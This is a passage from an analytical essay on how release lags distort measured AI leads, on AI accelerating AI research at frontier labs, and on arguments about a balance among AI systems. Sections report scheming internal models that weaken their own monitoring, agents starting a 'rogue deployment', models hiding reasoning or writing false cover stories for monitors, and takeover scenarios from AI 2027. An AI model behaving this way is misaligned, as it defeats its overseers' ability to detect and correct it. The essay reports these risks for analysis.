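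Her examples don't replace the missing scores. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and hundreds of other results show great strength in mathematics. She also mentions that unreleased OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. That was before GPT-6 Astra was released, so it is poor evidence of how far unreleased models were ahead of public ones in November.

Both companies have an interest in seeming to have something extraordinary in reserve. Anthropic had just gone public, and investors may pay more for its shares if they believe its internal models are far ahead of its products. But a company is unlikely to plan a story in which its own staff say that its best models can't be controlled and that its executives may put profits first. Many of Mills' sources seem to have been worried employees, who have a different reason to emphasise the models' power, since some insiders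 want companies to stop training new ones. The employees may still be right, but this motive is a reason to want numbers as well as their accounts.

The earlier cases show that "far more powerful" can describe gaps of very different sizes. People could fairly have described Mythos Preview that way in March, when it was about six months ahead of Opus 4.6. An engineer at Anthropic might have said the same of Model 2 in July after watching it find faults that Mythos 5 had missed, although it was only about a month ahead on the general index.

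## How unequal release lags distort measured leads

Public comparisons date a developer's progress by its releases, so they measure a lead correctly only if both developers waited equally long. Suppose developer A reaches a capability at time a and releases it after a lag of dA. Developer B reaches the same capability at time b and releases it after a lag of dB. The true lead is b − a. Outsiders see only the two release dates, a + dA and b + dB, and subtract one from the other:

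measured lead = (b + dB) − (a + dA) = (b − a) − (dA − dB)

Equal release lags don't distort the measured lead between two developers, even if both lags are a year long. If the leader's lag is longer, its lead looks smaller than it is, and if the follower's lag is longer, the lead looks larger.

Suppose developer A's staff start using a model on 1 January and A releases it on 1 June. Developer B's staff start using an equally good model on 1 August, and B releases it on 1 September. A's true lead is seven months, but its lead measured by release dates is only 7 − (5 − 1) = 3 months, because A took five months to release its model and B took one. If B's staff had instead started using their model on 1 April and B had released it on 1 May, A's true lead would be three months and its measured lead 3 − (5 − 1) = −1 month, so B would seem to have been a month ahead.

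The public order reverses whenever the leader's extra waiting is longer than its true lead, so close races are the easiest to get wrong. Unequal lags can also exaggerate a lead. If A had waited one month before release and B five, the same true lead of three months would have looked like seven.

Something like this reversal may have happened in spring 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to a table by Epoch AI, and Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. By those dates, OpenAI was almost seven weeks ahead with a model of roughly this class. But Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview, which was about as good as Fable 5 at everyday programming, since 24 February. The earliest known date for GPT-5.5 is 2 April, when outsiders were testing it for biosecurity. If OpenAI's staff got the model around then, Anthropic was about five weeks ahead. But OpenAI's staff may well have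 had it earlier, and the models aren't exactly equal, so the true order is unknown.

For a model that never goes on sale, such as Mythos Preview, dA lasts until customers can get the same capability in another model.

Many comparisons use scores on a given date instead of months. If both developers improve steadily by r points a year, each one's best product is r × d points behind its best internal model, with d in years. Subtracting one product's score from the other's gives

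measured difference = true difference − r(dA − dB)

At 15 ECI points a year, a four-month difference in release lags hides 15 × 4/12 = 5 points, which is large given that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are only about eight points apart.

Equal lags don't always cancel when the lead is measured in points. Suppose both developers wait four months to release a model, but A improves by 18 points a year and B by 12. A's products are then six points behind its internal models and B's are four points behind, so the public comparison hides two points of A's lead. A lead measured in months doesn't have this problem. Models also arrive in jumps, so the gap between a company's internal and public models grows when its staff get a better model and shrinks when customers get it.

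### Do leaders wait longer than followers?

Public comparisons understate a leading developer's lead only if the leader takes longer to release its models than the follower does. People often say that these comparisons understate the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic because both have better models internally than they sell. That alone doesn't establish the claim, since every developer has a model before it sells it.

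Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has worked on open models, thinks that the Chinese company Z.ai takes "likely days, not months" to release a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months (Interconnects, *GLM-5.3*, August 2026). Z.ai can use the time that they take for testing to raise its scores further. Lambert thinks this is probably the main reason Chinese developers stay so close to the frontier. He places SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, nearer to the Chinese companies than to OpenAI and Anthropic. In an earlier post, he had guessed that Anthropic was the slowest, sometimes taking months, with OpenAI somewhere in the middle (Interconnects, *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, November 2025).

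Lambert has visited several Chinese developers, but he gives no dates for when any developer's staff first used a model. Z.ai's release timing offers some indirect support for his view of the company. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its much longer post-training. It came out about two months after GLM-5.2, so Z.ai can't have had the finished model for long unless it began the extra training well before releasing GLM-5.2.

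The dates developers do publish are less tidy. The table combines Epoch AI's dates with those reported for three Chinese models. Anyone can download the parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model and run it.

| Model | Earlier date | Later date | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | First published, 20 December 2024 | Release, 16 April 2025 | Nearly 4 months |
| xAI's Grok-3 mini | First published, 19 February 2025 | Beta version for software developers, 9 April 2025 | 7 weeks |
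| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | Preview on sale, 17 April 2025 | Final version, 17 June 2025 | 2 months |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | First published, 5 September 2025 | Later version, 24 September 2025 | 19 days |
| DeepSeek V4 | Preview, 24 April 2026 | Still a preview in mid-July 2026 | At least 12 weeks |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Release, 16 July 2026 | Promised date for weights, 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
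| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Announcement, August 2026 | Promised date for weights | 2 weeks |

None of these intervals is a release lag, because none starts on the day staff began using the model. The lag for o3 was probably at least as long as its interval, since OpenAI must have had some version of the model when it announced o3. The same may be true of Grok-3 mini, unless people could already use it in xAI's own app.

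Customers could already use Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 by the earlier date, so the lag had ended by then. Dating these models by their final versions or the release of their weights adds between eleven days and several months to the follower's apparent lag, and the same amount to the leader's measured lead.

DeepSeek shows most clearly that followers don't always release quickly. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) calls V4 "long-awaited", and the company released it only as a preview in April 2026. V4 had already missed two target dates, according to Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Expected to Launch in Late April with Massive Parameter Scale*. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* reports that the company spent months reworking its software for Huawei's chips. That explanation comes from a social media account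 affiliated with Chinese state television, which has a reason to present a delay as a strategy.

Part of that work may have taken place before V4 was usable. But *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, citing Reuters, adds that DeepSeek gave Huawei a prerelease version and several weeks to prepare. DeepSeek's release lag was therefore probably at least several weeks and could have been months, which would match many American lags.

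Google and Meta have also held back strong models while trailing competitors. In July 2026, Interconnects ranked developers by their best public models and put Google seventh, based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google shelved the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro that year. If its staff already had a working version in July, the ranking made Google look further behind than it was. Meta held back Llama 4 Behemoth in 2025. Although otherwise quite open, Alibaba usually sold its largest models through its cloud service without publishing the weights, so comparisons limited to open-weight models missed its best work.

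Z.ai may also be slowing its releases. It gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and said the full weights would follow after its safety evaluations, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The common claim is probably right for Anthropic compared with Z.ai and Moonshot. Anthropic's customers waited three to four months for roughly the capability of Mythos Preview, and there is no sign that either Chinese company held back a model that long. The claim is less convincing for OpenAI's routine releases, and there is no good reason to assume it when the follower is DeepSeek, Google or Meta. Reports of much stronger unreleased models, such as Infobae's, concern only Anthropic and OpenAI. But American reporters have far more sources at those two companies than in Hangzhou or Beijing, so the lack of similar stories about Chinese developers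 is weak evidence that they have none.

### Correcting the published estimates

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Since the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, people often use these figures as estimates of the American lead.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind since January. For each day up to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model anywhere was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated the index. If the open-weight model beat an older closed model in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up.

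That rule is generous to open-weight models. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro, available since 18 November, had scored 153.5, so by score alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Epoch AI calculates that the average lag would rise from four months to six if an open-weight model had to beat the older model's score outright. It also found an average gap of eight points (90% interval 7 to 11). At 14 or 15 points a year, that is between six and seven months, which fits the stricter rule better.

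Epoch AI lists two reasons why four months may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and leading closed developers don't always release their best models. The second reason accounts only for the leader's unreleased models. Followers have unreleased models too, and the index was also missing some that they had released. Epoch AI's table has no score for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released a month before the estimate. If V4-Pro was better than Kimi K2.6, including it would have reduced the measured lead.

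In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. On the 32-step simulated network attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

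Both estimates use release dates, so both need the same correction:

true lead = measured lead + (dA − dB)

If each lag can be one to six months, the difference between them can be −5 to +5 months. The next table applies this range to Epoch AI's four-month figure.

| Lag of the closed developer | Lag of the open-weight developer | True lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months | 2 weeks | 6.5 months |
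| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 2 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | −1 month |

On the same assumption, AISI's range of four to seven months becomes −1 to 12 months. That is consistent with almost any view of the race, but the extremes are unlikely. If every lag between one and six months is equally likely and the two lags are independent, the chance that the error exceeds x months in either direction is (1 − x/5)². That is 36% for two months and 4% for four. Lambert's view would shift the range upwards. If open-weight developers wait no more than a month and closed ones wait between one and six, Epoch AI's four months becomes a true lead of four to ten.

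Correcting AISI's results for release lags could move two followers in opposite directions. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5, was five months behind. If Anthropic waited two months to release Opus 4.6 and one to release Opus 4.5, while Z.ai waited a week and DeepSeek three months, Anthropic's true lead would be nearly six months over Z.ai but only three over DeepSeek. These lags are invented but plausible, and they reverse the order of the two Chinese companies.

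Other estimates fall within a fairly narrow range, but they all rely on release dates, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error. Better benchmarks wouldn't remove such an error. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. After Kimi K3's release, Interconnects put the lead at three to five months, down from six to nine. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research found a lead of 5.7 months for cyberattacks. The latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October, is six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on cyber benchmarks.

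A change in release lags can also look like a change in the true lead. In AISI's earlier tests, open-weight models from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind, so the measured lead had shrunk. If American companies had begun to wait two months longer to release models and Chinese companies had not, the measured lead would have fallen by two months even if the true lead had not changed. This probably doesn't explain AISI's result, because Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 seem to have come out on a normal schedule. It is a more serious problem for comparisons with Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which came out after unusually long or eventful waits.

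A follower that is four months behind also won't necessarily reach today's frontier in four months. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already brought two of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI's estimate compares GLM-5.2 with models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

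Insiders at a leading company can make a different mistake. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. If he was comparing Anthropic's internal models with what Chinese companies had released, he was subtracting a from b + dB:

(b + dB) − a = (b − a) + dB

Comparing the leader's internal model with the follower's public one always overstates the lead by the follower's full release lag. A company's staff can easily make this comparison because they know their own internal models but have to guess at everyone else's.

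Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts Amodei's estimate with the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later, as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. Kimi K3 did rival Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on important general benchmarks. But according to The Decoder, AISI and CAISI then tested it together and found it far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, although ahead of GLM-5.2. Amodei's estimate was about cyber capabilities, so Kimi K3 doesn't refute it.

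### Followers who learn from the leader

So far we have assumed that B's date b doesn't depend on A's decision to release. In practice, followers learn from the models that leaders release. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company finds a new method and deploys a much better model, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. If the leader doesn't release its model, the others start this work later.

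Let s be the number of months that B loses for each extra month A withholds its model. It is 0 if B doesn't depend on A at all and 1 if B can't start catching up until A releases. Each extra month of withholding adds s months to A's true lead and takes 1 − s months off its measured lead.

In the first example, the true lead was seven months, A's lag was five, B's was one, and the measured lead was three. If A had waited only one month and B worked independently, the measured lead would have been the full seven months. If B instead depended entirely on A's release, it would have caught up four months sooner, and the true and measured leads would both have been three months. The formula for correcting a measured lead still works, because it is only arithmetic on four dates, but it doesn't give what the leads would have been if A had released earlier.

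Estimates of s depend largely on how much followers gain by training on a leader's outputs. Followers have a strong motive to do this, because Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that such training can cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, though not ten-fold. It doesn't take much data, since researchers have transferred much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Claude. Leaders could make this training much harder by keeping their best models for themselves or for chosen customers.

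Lambert thinks the effect is small. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's gains to more reinforcement learning on more varied tasks, and he argues that a company can't copy the software and training tasks for that from another model's answers. He makes a similar argument about Kimi K3. But followers can also copy ideas, and there is better evidence that they depend on leaders for those. After OpenAI released o1, several other companies had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less computing. Copying an idea still takes time. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might take.

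Therefore, s probably varies. It may be close to 1 just after a leader discovers a method that nobody else understands yet, and close to 0 when everyone is scaling up methods they already know. It may be high in cybersecurity, because the products that followers can buy refuse or divert most advanced requests, which leaves followers few good answers to copy. That could be one reason Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing attacks than its general scores suggested.

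What the leader withholds also matters. Part of what followers learn is that something can be done, and an announcement is enough to show them that. Anthropic's published results for Mythos Preview gave competitors a target and a reason to spend money on reaching it, but no outputs to train on. Competitors get none of these from a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

A company's release lag can also depend on its true lead, if the company decides when to release by watching its rivals. If a leader keeps its best model internal until a competitor is about to match it, its measured lead will stay near zero whether its true lead is one month or ten.

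## Why the gap matters more when AI speeds up AI research

A developer that uses its internal model for AI research can finish the next model sooner. Customers still get each model some months after staff do, so the same lag leaves the public model further behind the internal one than it would if staff worked without AI help.

### How a fixed lag hides a growing gap

Staff at an AI company use a new model to write training code, run experiments and analyse results, which helps them finish the next model sooner. That model is better at research, so it may shorten the time to the one after it. Meanwhile, customers have the model that staff were using one release lag earlier.

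The research speed-up is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. If it stays constant during the lag,

hidden progress = research speed-up × release lag

where hidden progress means months of work at the ordinary pace, without AI help. The table applies this to a lag of four months. It assumes that, at the ordinary pace, the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months and the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year.

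| Research speed-up | Ordinary progress hidden | Doubling time of task length | Internal task length compared with public | ECI points hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 2 times | 4.7 |
| 2 | 8 months | 2 months | 4 times | 9.3 |
| 4 | 16 months | 1 month | 16 times | 18.7 |
| 5 | 20 months | 24 days | 32 times | 23.3 |

If AI made research five times faster, a company that still released every model after four months, as it always had, could be ahead of its own products by twenty months of progress at the old pace. That is a little less than the time between the releases of GPT-4 and o1.

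A lag also hides changes in speed. Suppose public releases are four months behind the company's internal models, and the speed-up rises evenly from 2 to 4 over those months. The average speed-up is 3, so the company makes 12 months of ordinary progress. Outsiders who study the newest releases see only the earlier speed-up of 2, and would estimate the hidden progress at eight months.

The gap keeps growing only if the speed-up compounds. Suppose a company needs six months to build a model, and each model speeds up research by a factor of 1.5. The next models take 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months, so the company finishes four models in about 14 months instead of 24. If the public gets each model four months after it is finished, the public is one model behind when the company finishes its second, and two behind when it finishes its fourth. But if each model also requires 1.5 times as much research as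 the last, the two effects cancel and every model takes six months. Much of the disagreement about AI speeding up AI research is about which effect is stronger.

A company could keep the gap constant by halving its release lag whenever research doubled in speed. This would be hard to do safely, because some of the lag is time for testing. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each faster cycle leaves less time to check a model before it starts helping to build the next one.

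### Why release can become optional

Developers now earn money from a strong model mainly by selling access to it. But a model that can do the work of AI researchers is valuable to its developer even if nobody else uses it. Stix and colleagues call AI researchers a frontier company's scarcest and most valuable labour. They argue that if a company could expand from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions, its income from customers might look small by comparison. They also expect companies to become more secretive, since competitors can use a released model too.

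Computing power is another reason, because a chip serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. While a model is only modestly useful in research, selling access is probably the better use of the chips, but this changes as the model gets better at research. Companies already use far more computing per person than their customers do. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, guesses that they run their own models with about 10,000 times as much. The figure is very loose, but it suggests that staff can do things with a public model that customers can't.

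Sales still matter because they help pay for the chips. A company that stopped selling models would need investors willing to wait for the results of its research. Some may be willing to do this for a company like Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that says its first product will be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Anthropic, which has just gone public, would have more trouble justifying a lack of income to its shareholders.

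Companies are more likely to compromise by selling older or smaller models and keeping the model that is best at research for themselves. They can also sell their best model without its research ability, much as Anthropic does with Fable 5. When Fable 5 went on sale, the public still had no model as good as Mythos 5 for AI research.

### Two accounts of where this could go

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes this process at a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In early 2026, its model Agent-1 helps it improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it could without AI. In January 2027, Agent-2 raises that to three times. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, officially because the model is dangerous, but also because it wants to focus on its own research.

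Agent-3 follows in March and speeds up AI research by a factor of 4, rising to 10 by June. The public gets a smaller, cheaper version in July. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which speeds up research by a factor of 50. Outsiders learn of Agent-4's dangers only in October, when an employee leaks a memo to a newspaper.

If algorithms improve 4 to 10 times faster than usual, the four months between Agent-3 and its public version bring 16 to 40 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress. The overall gain is smaller because the forecast attributes only about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If progress from computing power continues at its ordinary pace, the four months bring 10 to 22 months' worth of overall progress.

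The story isn't evidence that any of this will happen. Its most realistic detail may be that OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal for both safety and competitive reasons. An outsider who heard only the official explanation couldn't tell how much each reason mattered.

Stix and colleagues describe two dangers of using such models internally without proper oversight. The first is **loss of control**. A company might unknowingly give research work to a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The model could then gain access to computing power, code and data through its ordinary duties, and might also be able to change how its successors are trained or monitored. If the company also used the model for safety research, the model could weaken the work meant to catch it.

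Many people can notice a model's faults once it is released, but an internal model only has to deceive its own company. Stix and colleagues also think that companies have weaker reasons to make internal models safe, because customers never see them. They acknowledge that this part of their argument is speculative. In 2025 there was no public evidence of what internal models had permission to do.

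METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge. This falls far short of taking over a company's research, but it makes the first step of the scenario plausible with existing models. According to Mills, researchers also say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. She doesn't report how often this happens.

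The second danger is **undetected concentration of power**. If AI research sped up enormously inside one company, the few people who controlled its models could gain economic and political power before governments or voters noticed. Stix and colleagues suggest that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

To overpower a government, a company would need a much larger gap than any known so far. An eight-month lead would be worth a lot of money but probably wouldn't be enough. A lead of several years might be, and the government could still be basing its plans on public models.

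### How large the speed-up is now

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was "far from" able to fully automate research and development, and called the resulting risk "very low". METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that it didn't adequately support the conclusion. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and imprecise questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the remaining evidence wasn't public. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it. Human researchers working faster with AI assistance can be enough to set off the mechanism described above.

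By August the question had become whether the rate of progress had doubled. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than another factor such as more computing power. Anthropic has said it plans to have better protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its AI development by the time it crosses the threshold.

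In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and called exceeding two "plausible", although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless given the uncertainty, but it determined what the public was told. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

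In September Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures the share of work Claude led, not how much faster the work went. A model could save little time if it led only the easiest quarter of the work, and it could save a lot by helping people without leading any of it. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in speed that month.

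The best newer evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to thezvi, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows how much the estimates vary.

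| Estimate | Times the earlier pace | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Anthropic's capability index, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, same index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The newest unreleased models added |
| METR, other analyses of benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different choices of method |
| METR, other companies' models included | 1.4 | A wider set of models |
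| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | All the evidence, including what the public can't see |

The first two rows show how hidden models affect public estimates. Anyone looking only at released models could argue, as Anthropic had in September, that Mythos Preview brought a single jump, after which progress returned to its old speed. thezvi notes that this explanation fails once the newer internal models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Rodriguez adds that METR's data included three internal models better than any the public had seen.

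METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, so the research speed-up is smaller than the total acceleration. If Anthropic now makes two units of progress in the time that used to produce one, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit. Without AI it would make 1.2 units, so the research speed-up is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The size of the gap depends on the full twofold pace, whatever its cause, so a four-month release lag at Anthropic would now create a gap equal to about eight months of progress at the earlier pace.

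METR's judgement carries some weight because it went against expectations. thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR also doesn't take payment from AI companies, although the companies give it access to their models.

But outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. Both reasons are plausible, but they imply that the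 public will learn less about the acceleration as it becomes more important to competitors.

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on its observations of current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the prospectus, says that this model probably hasn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold counts expected progress as well as observed progress.

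The evidence for **OpenAI** is weaker, because no outside group has published a similar investigation of the company. In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still choose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and they don't show how much faster its research has become. Its next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

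### What could keep the speed-up small

Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them far more than METR's estimate suggests. In informal polls in October, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a whole company.

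Even if the polls were right, the company could still be only twice as fast. If AI makes a share f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

Speeding up 55% of the work twelvefold makes the whole about twice as fast, because the remaining 45% still takes as long as before and now accounts for nearly all the time.

Experiments are the most important part of that remainder. Researchers have to try a new training method to know whether it works, and large trials occupy many chips for days or weeks. If experiments take 30% of a project's time and AI can't shorten them, the project can go at most about 3.3 times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Adding AI researchers doesn't increase the number of chips, but they could choose better experiments or run smaller ones, which would relax this limit but probably not remove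 it.

METR saw no evidence that a lack of computing power, experiments, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the finding. A company can also have enough chips when AI makes research twice as fast, but too few when AI makes it five times as fast.

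**Checking AI's work** can also use up the time saved. Suppose engineers spend 40% of their time writing code, 20% checking it and 40% on other things. AI cuts the writing time to a tenth, but it produces so much code that checking takes twice as long. The total time falls only to 4 + 40 + 40 = 84%, so the work gets done about 1.2 times as fast. A company can avoid some of the checking by letting AI approve its own code. Stix and colleagues worry that this will happen, because AI may produce more code than people can review. Human review is a safety measure, but it also slows the work, so a company in a race has a reason to weaken it.

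People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on average when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now very old. METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer ones, but it probably missed the most active AI users, mainly because programmers who expected large benefits were less willing to take part. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. The result may therefore understate how much time AI saves the kind of people who work at AI companies.

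Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raised a different objection in September in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He reads OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat, when one would expect them to rise if AI were rapidly becoming a better researcher. METR's later report found that most of the help at Anthropic came from AI assisting people rather than working independently, which is compatible with flat scores on independent research. Naam's objection is stronger against claims that AI will soon replace researchers altogether.

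METR's estimates also have weaknesses. They rely mostly on tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, which suggests that part of the acceleration may be specific to Anthropic or to the index it uses. The estimates could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

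AI probably already makes Anthropic's research more than 1.5 times as fast, though it is quite possible that the true figure is only 1.3. The evidence that the speed-up is compounding is much weaker. If it does compound, a calculation by Cotra, which she presents as naive, reaches superintelligence within a year. However, one year of faster progress can't show whether the next year will be faster again.

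### What measurement would show

The most direct test would be an experiment inside a company that randomly assigned similar research projects to two groups, one using the best internal model and the other a model from a year earlier. Both groups would pursue the same goal, such as reaching a given level of performance with half the computing power. The difference in how long they took would show how much the newer model speeds up research, without relying on researchers' own estimates of their productivity. Both groups would need the same number of chips, because extra chips could also speed up the work.

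The company would have to repeat the experiment with each new model against the same old one to find out whether the mechanism is compounding. Speed-ups of 1.7, then 2.2, then 3 would be strong evidence of compounding. If the result stayed near 1.7, a fixed release lag would hide more progress than before, but the gap wouldn't keep growing. The figure rose from 1.7 in Anthropic's system card to 1.9 in METR's report because METR added models to the same analysis, not because the experiment was repeated with a new model.

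Capability scores could provide a second check. If AI is speeding up AI research, scores plotted by the date staff first used each model should rise at an increasing rate over several generations while computing power grows at a constant rate. Plotting the scores by release date would show this change late and could make it hard to tell apart from a change in release lags.

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check this, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as exempt safety research. The delay will also slow progress very little, since it covers about 14 of the 120 days in a four-month lag and staff can still use the previous model. But it may serve as a small experiment.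 If the newest model matters as much as the staff polls suggest, Anthropic's capability research should become noticeably faster when each delay ends.

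## Whether hidden capability undermines the case for a balance among AI systems

An AI system much stronger than all others might be able to overpower companies, governments or humanity as a whole. Some writers think this is unlikely, because many others will also have strong AI and use it to defend themselves. Their argument depends on how close the strongest systems are in capability and who can use them, and unreleased models affect both.

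### The argument and who holds it

The argument has three premises:

- Several developers' best systems are close in capability.
- Defenders can use systems about as strong as those of any attacker, or as any rogue system acting against people's wishes.
- Systems of nearly equal strength can detect and stop one another.

If all three are true, no single system or developer can overpower the rest.

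Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, comes closest to holding all three. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the forecast gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though it also predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

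The forecast's worst ending has an AI kill almost everyone with engineered diseases that spread silently. Buterin's reply is partly arithmetic. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, that telling infected people within hours could cut it threefold, and that stronger immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together that is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, spreads from one person to about 15 others where nobody is immune. If defences cut transmission 18-fold, each case would lead to about 0.83 new cases and the outbreak would shrink. An engineered disease could be worse than measles, but Buterin's argument doesn't require the defences to work perfectly. He thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail would deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

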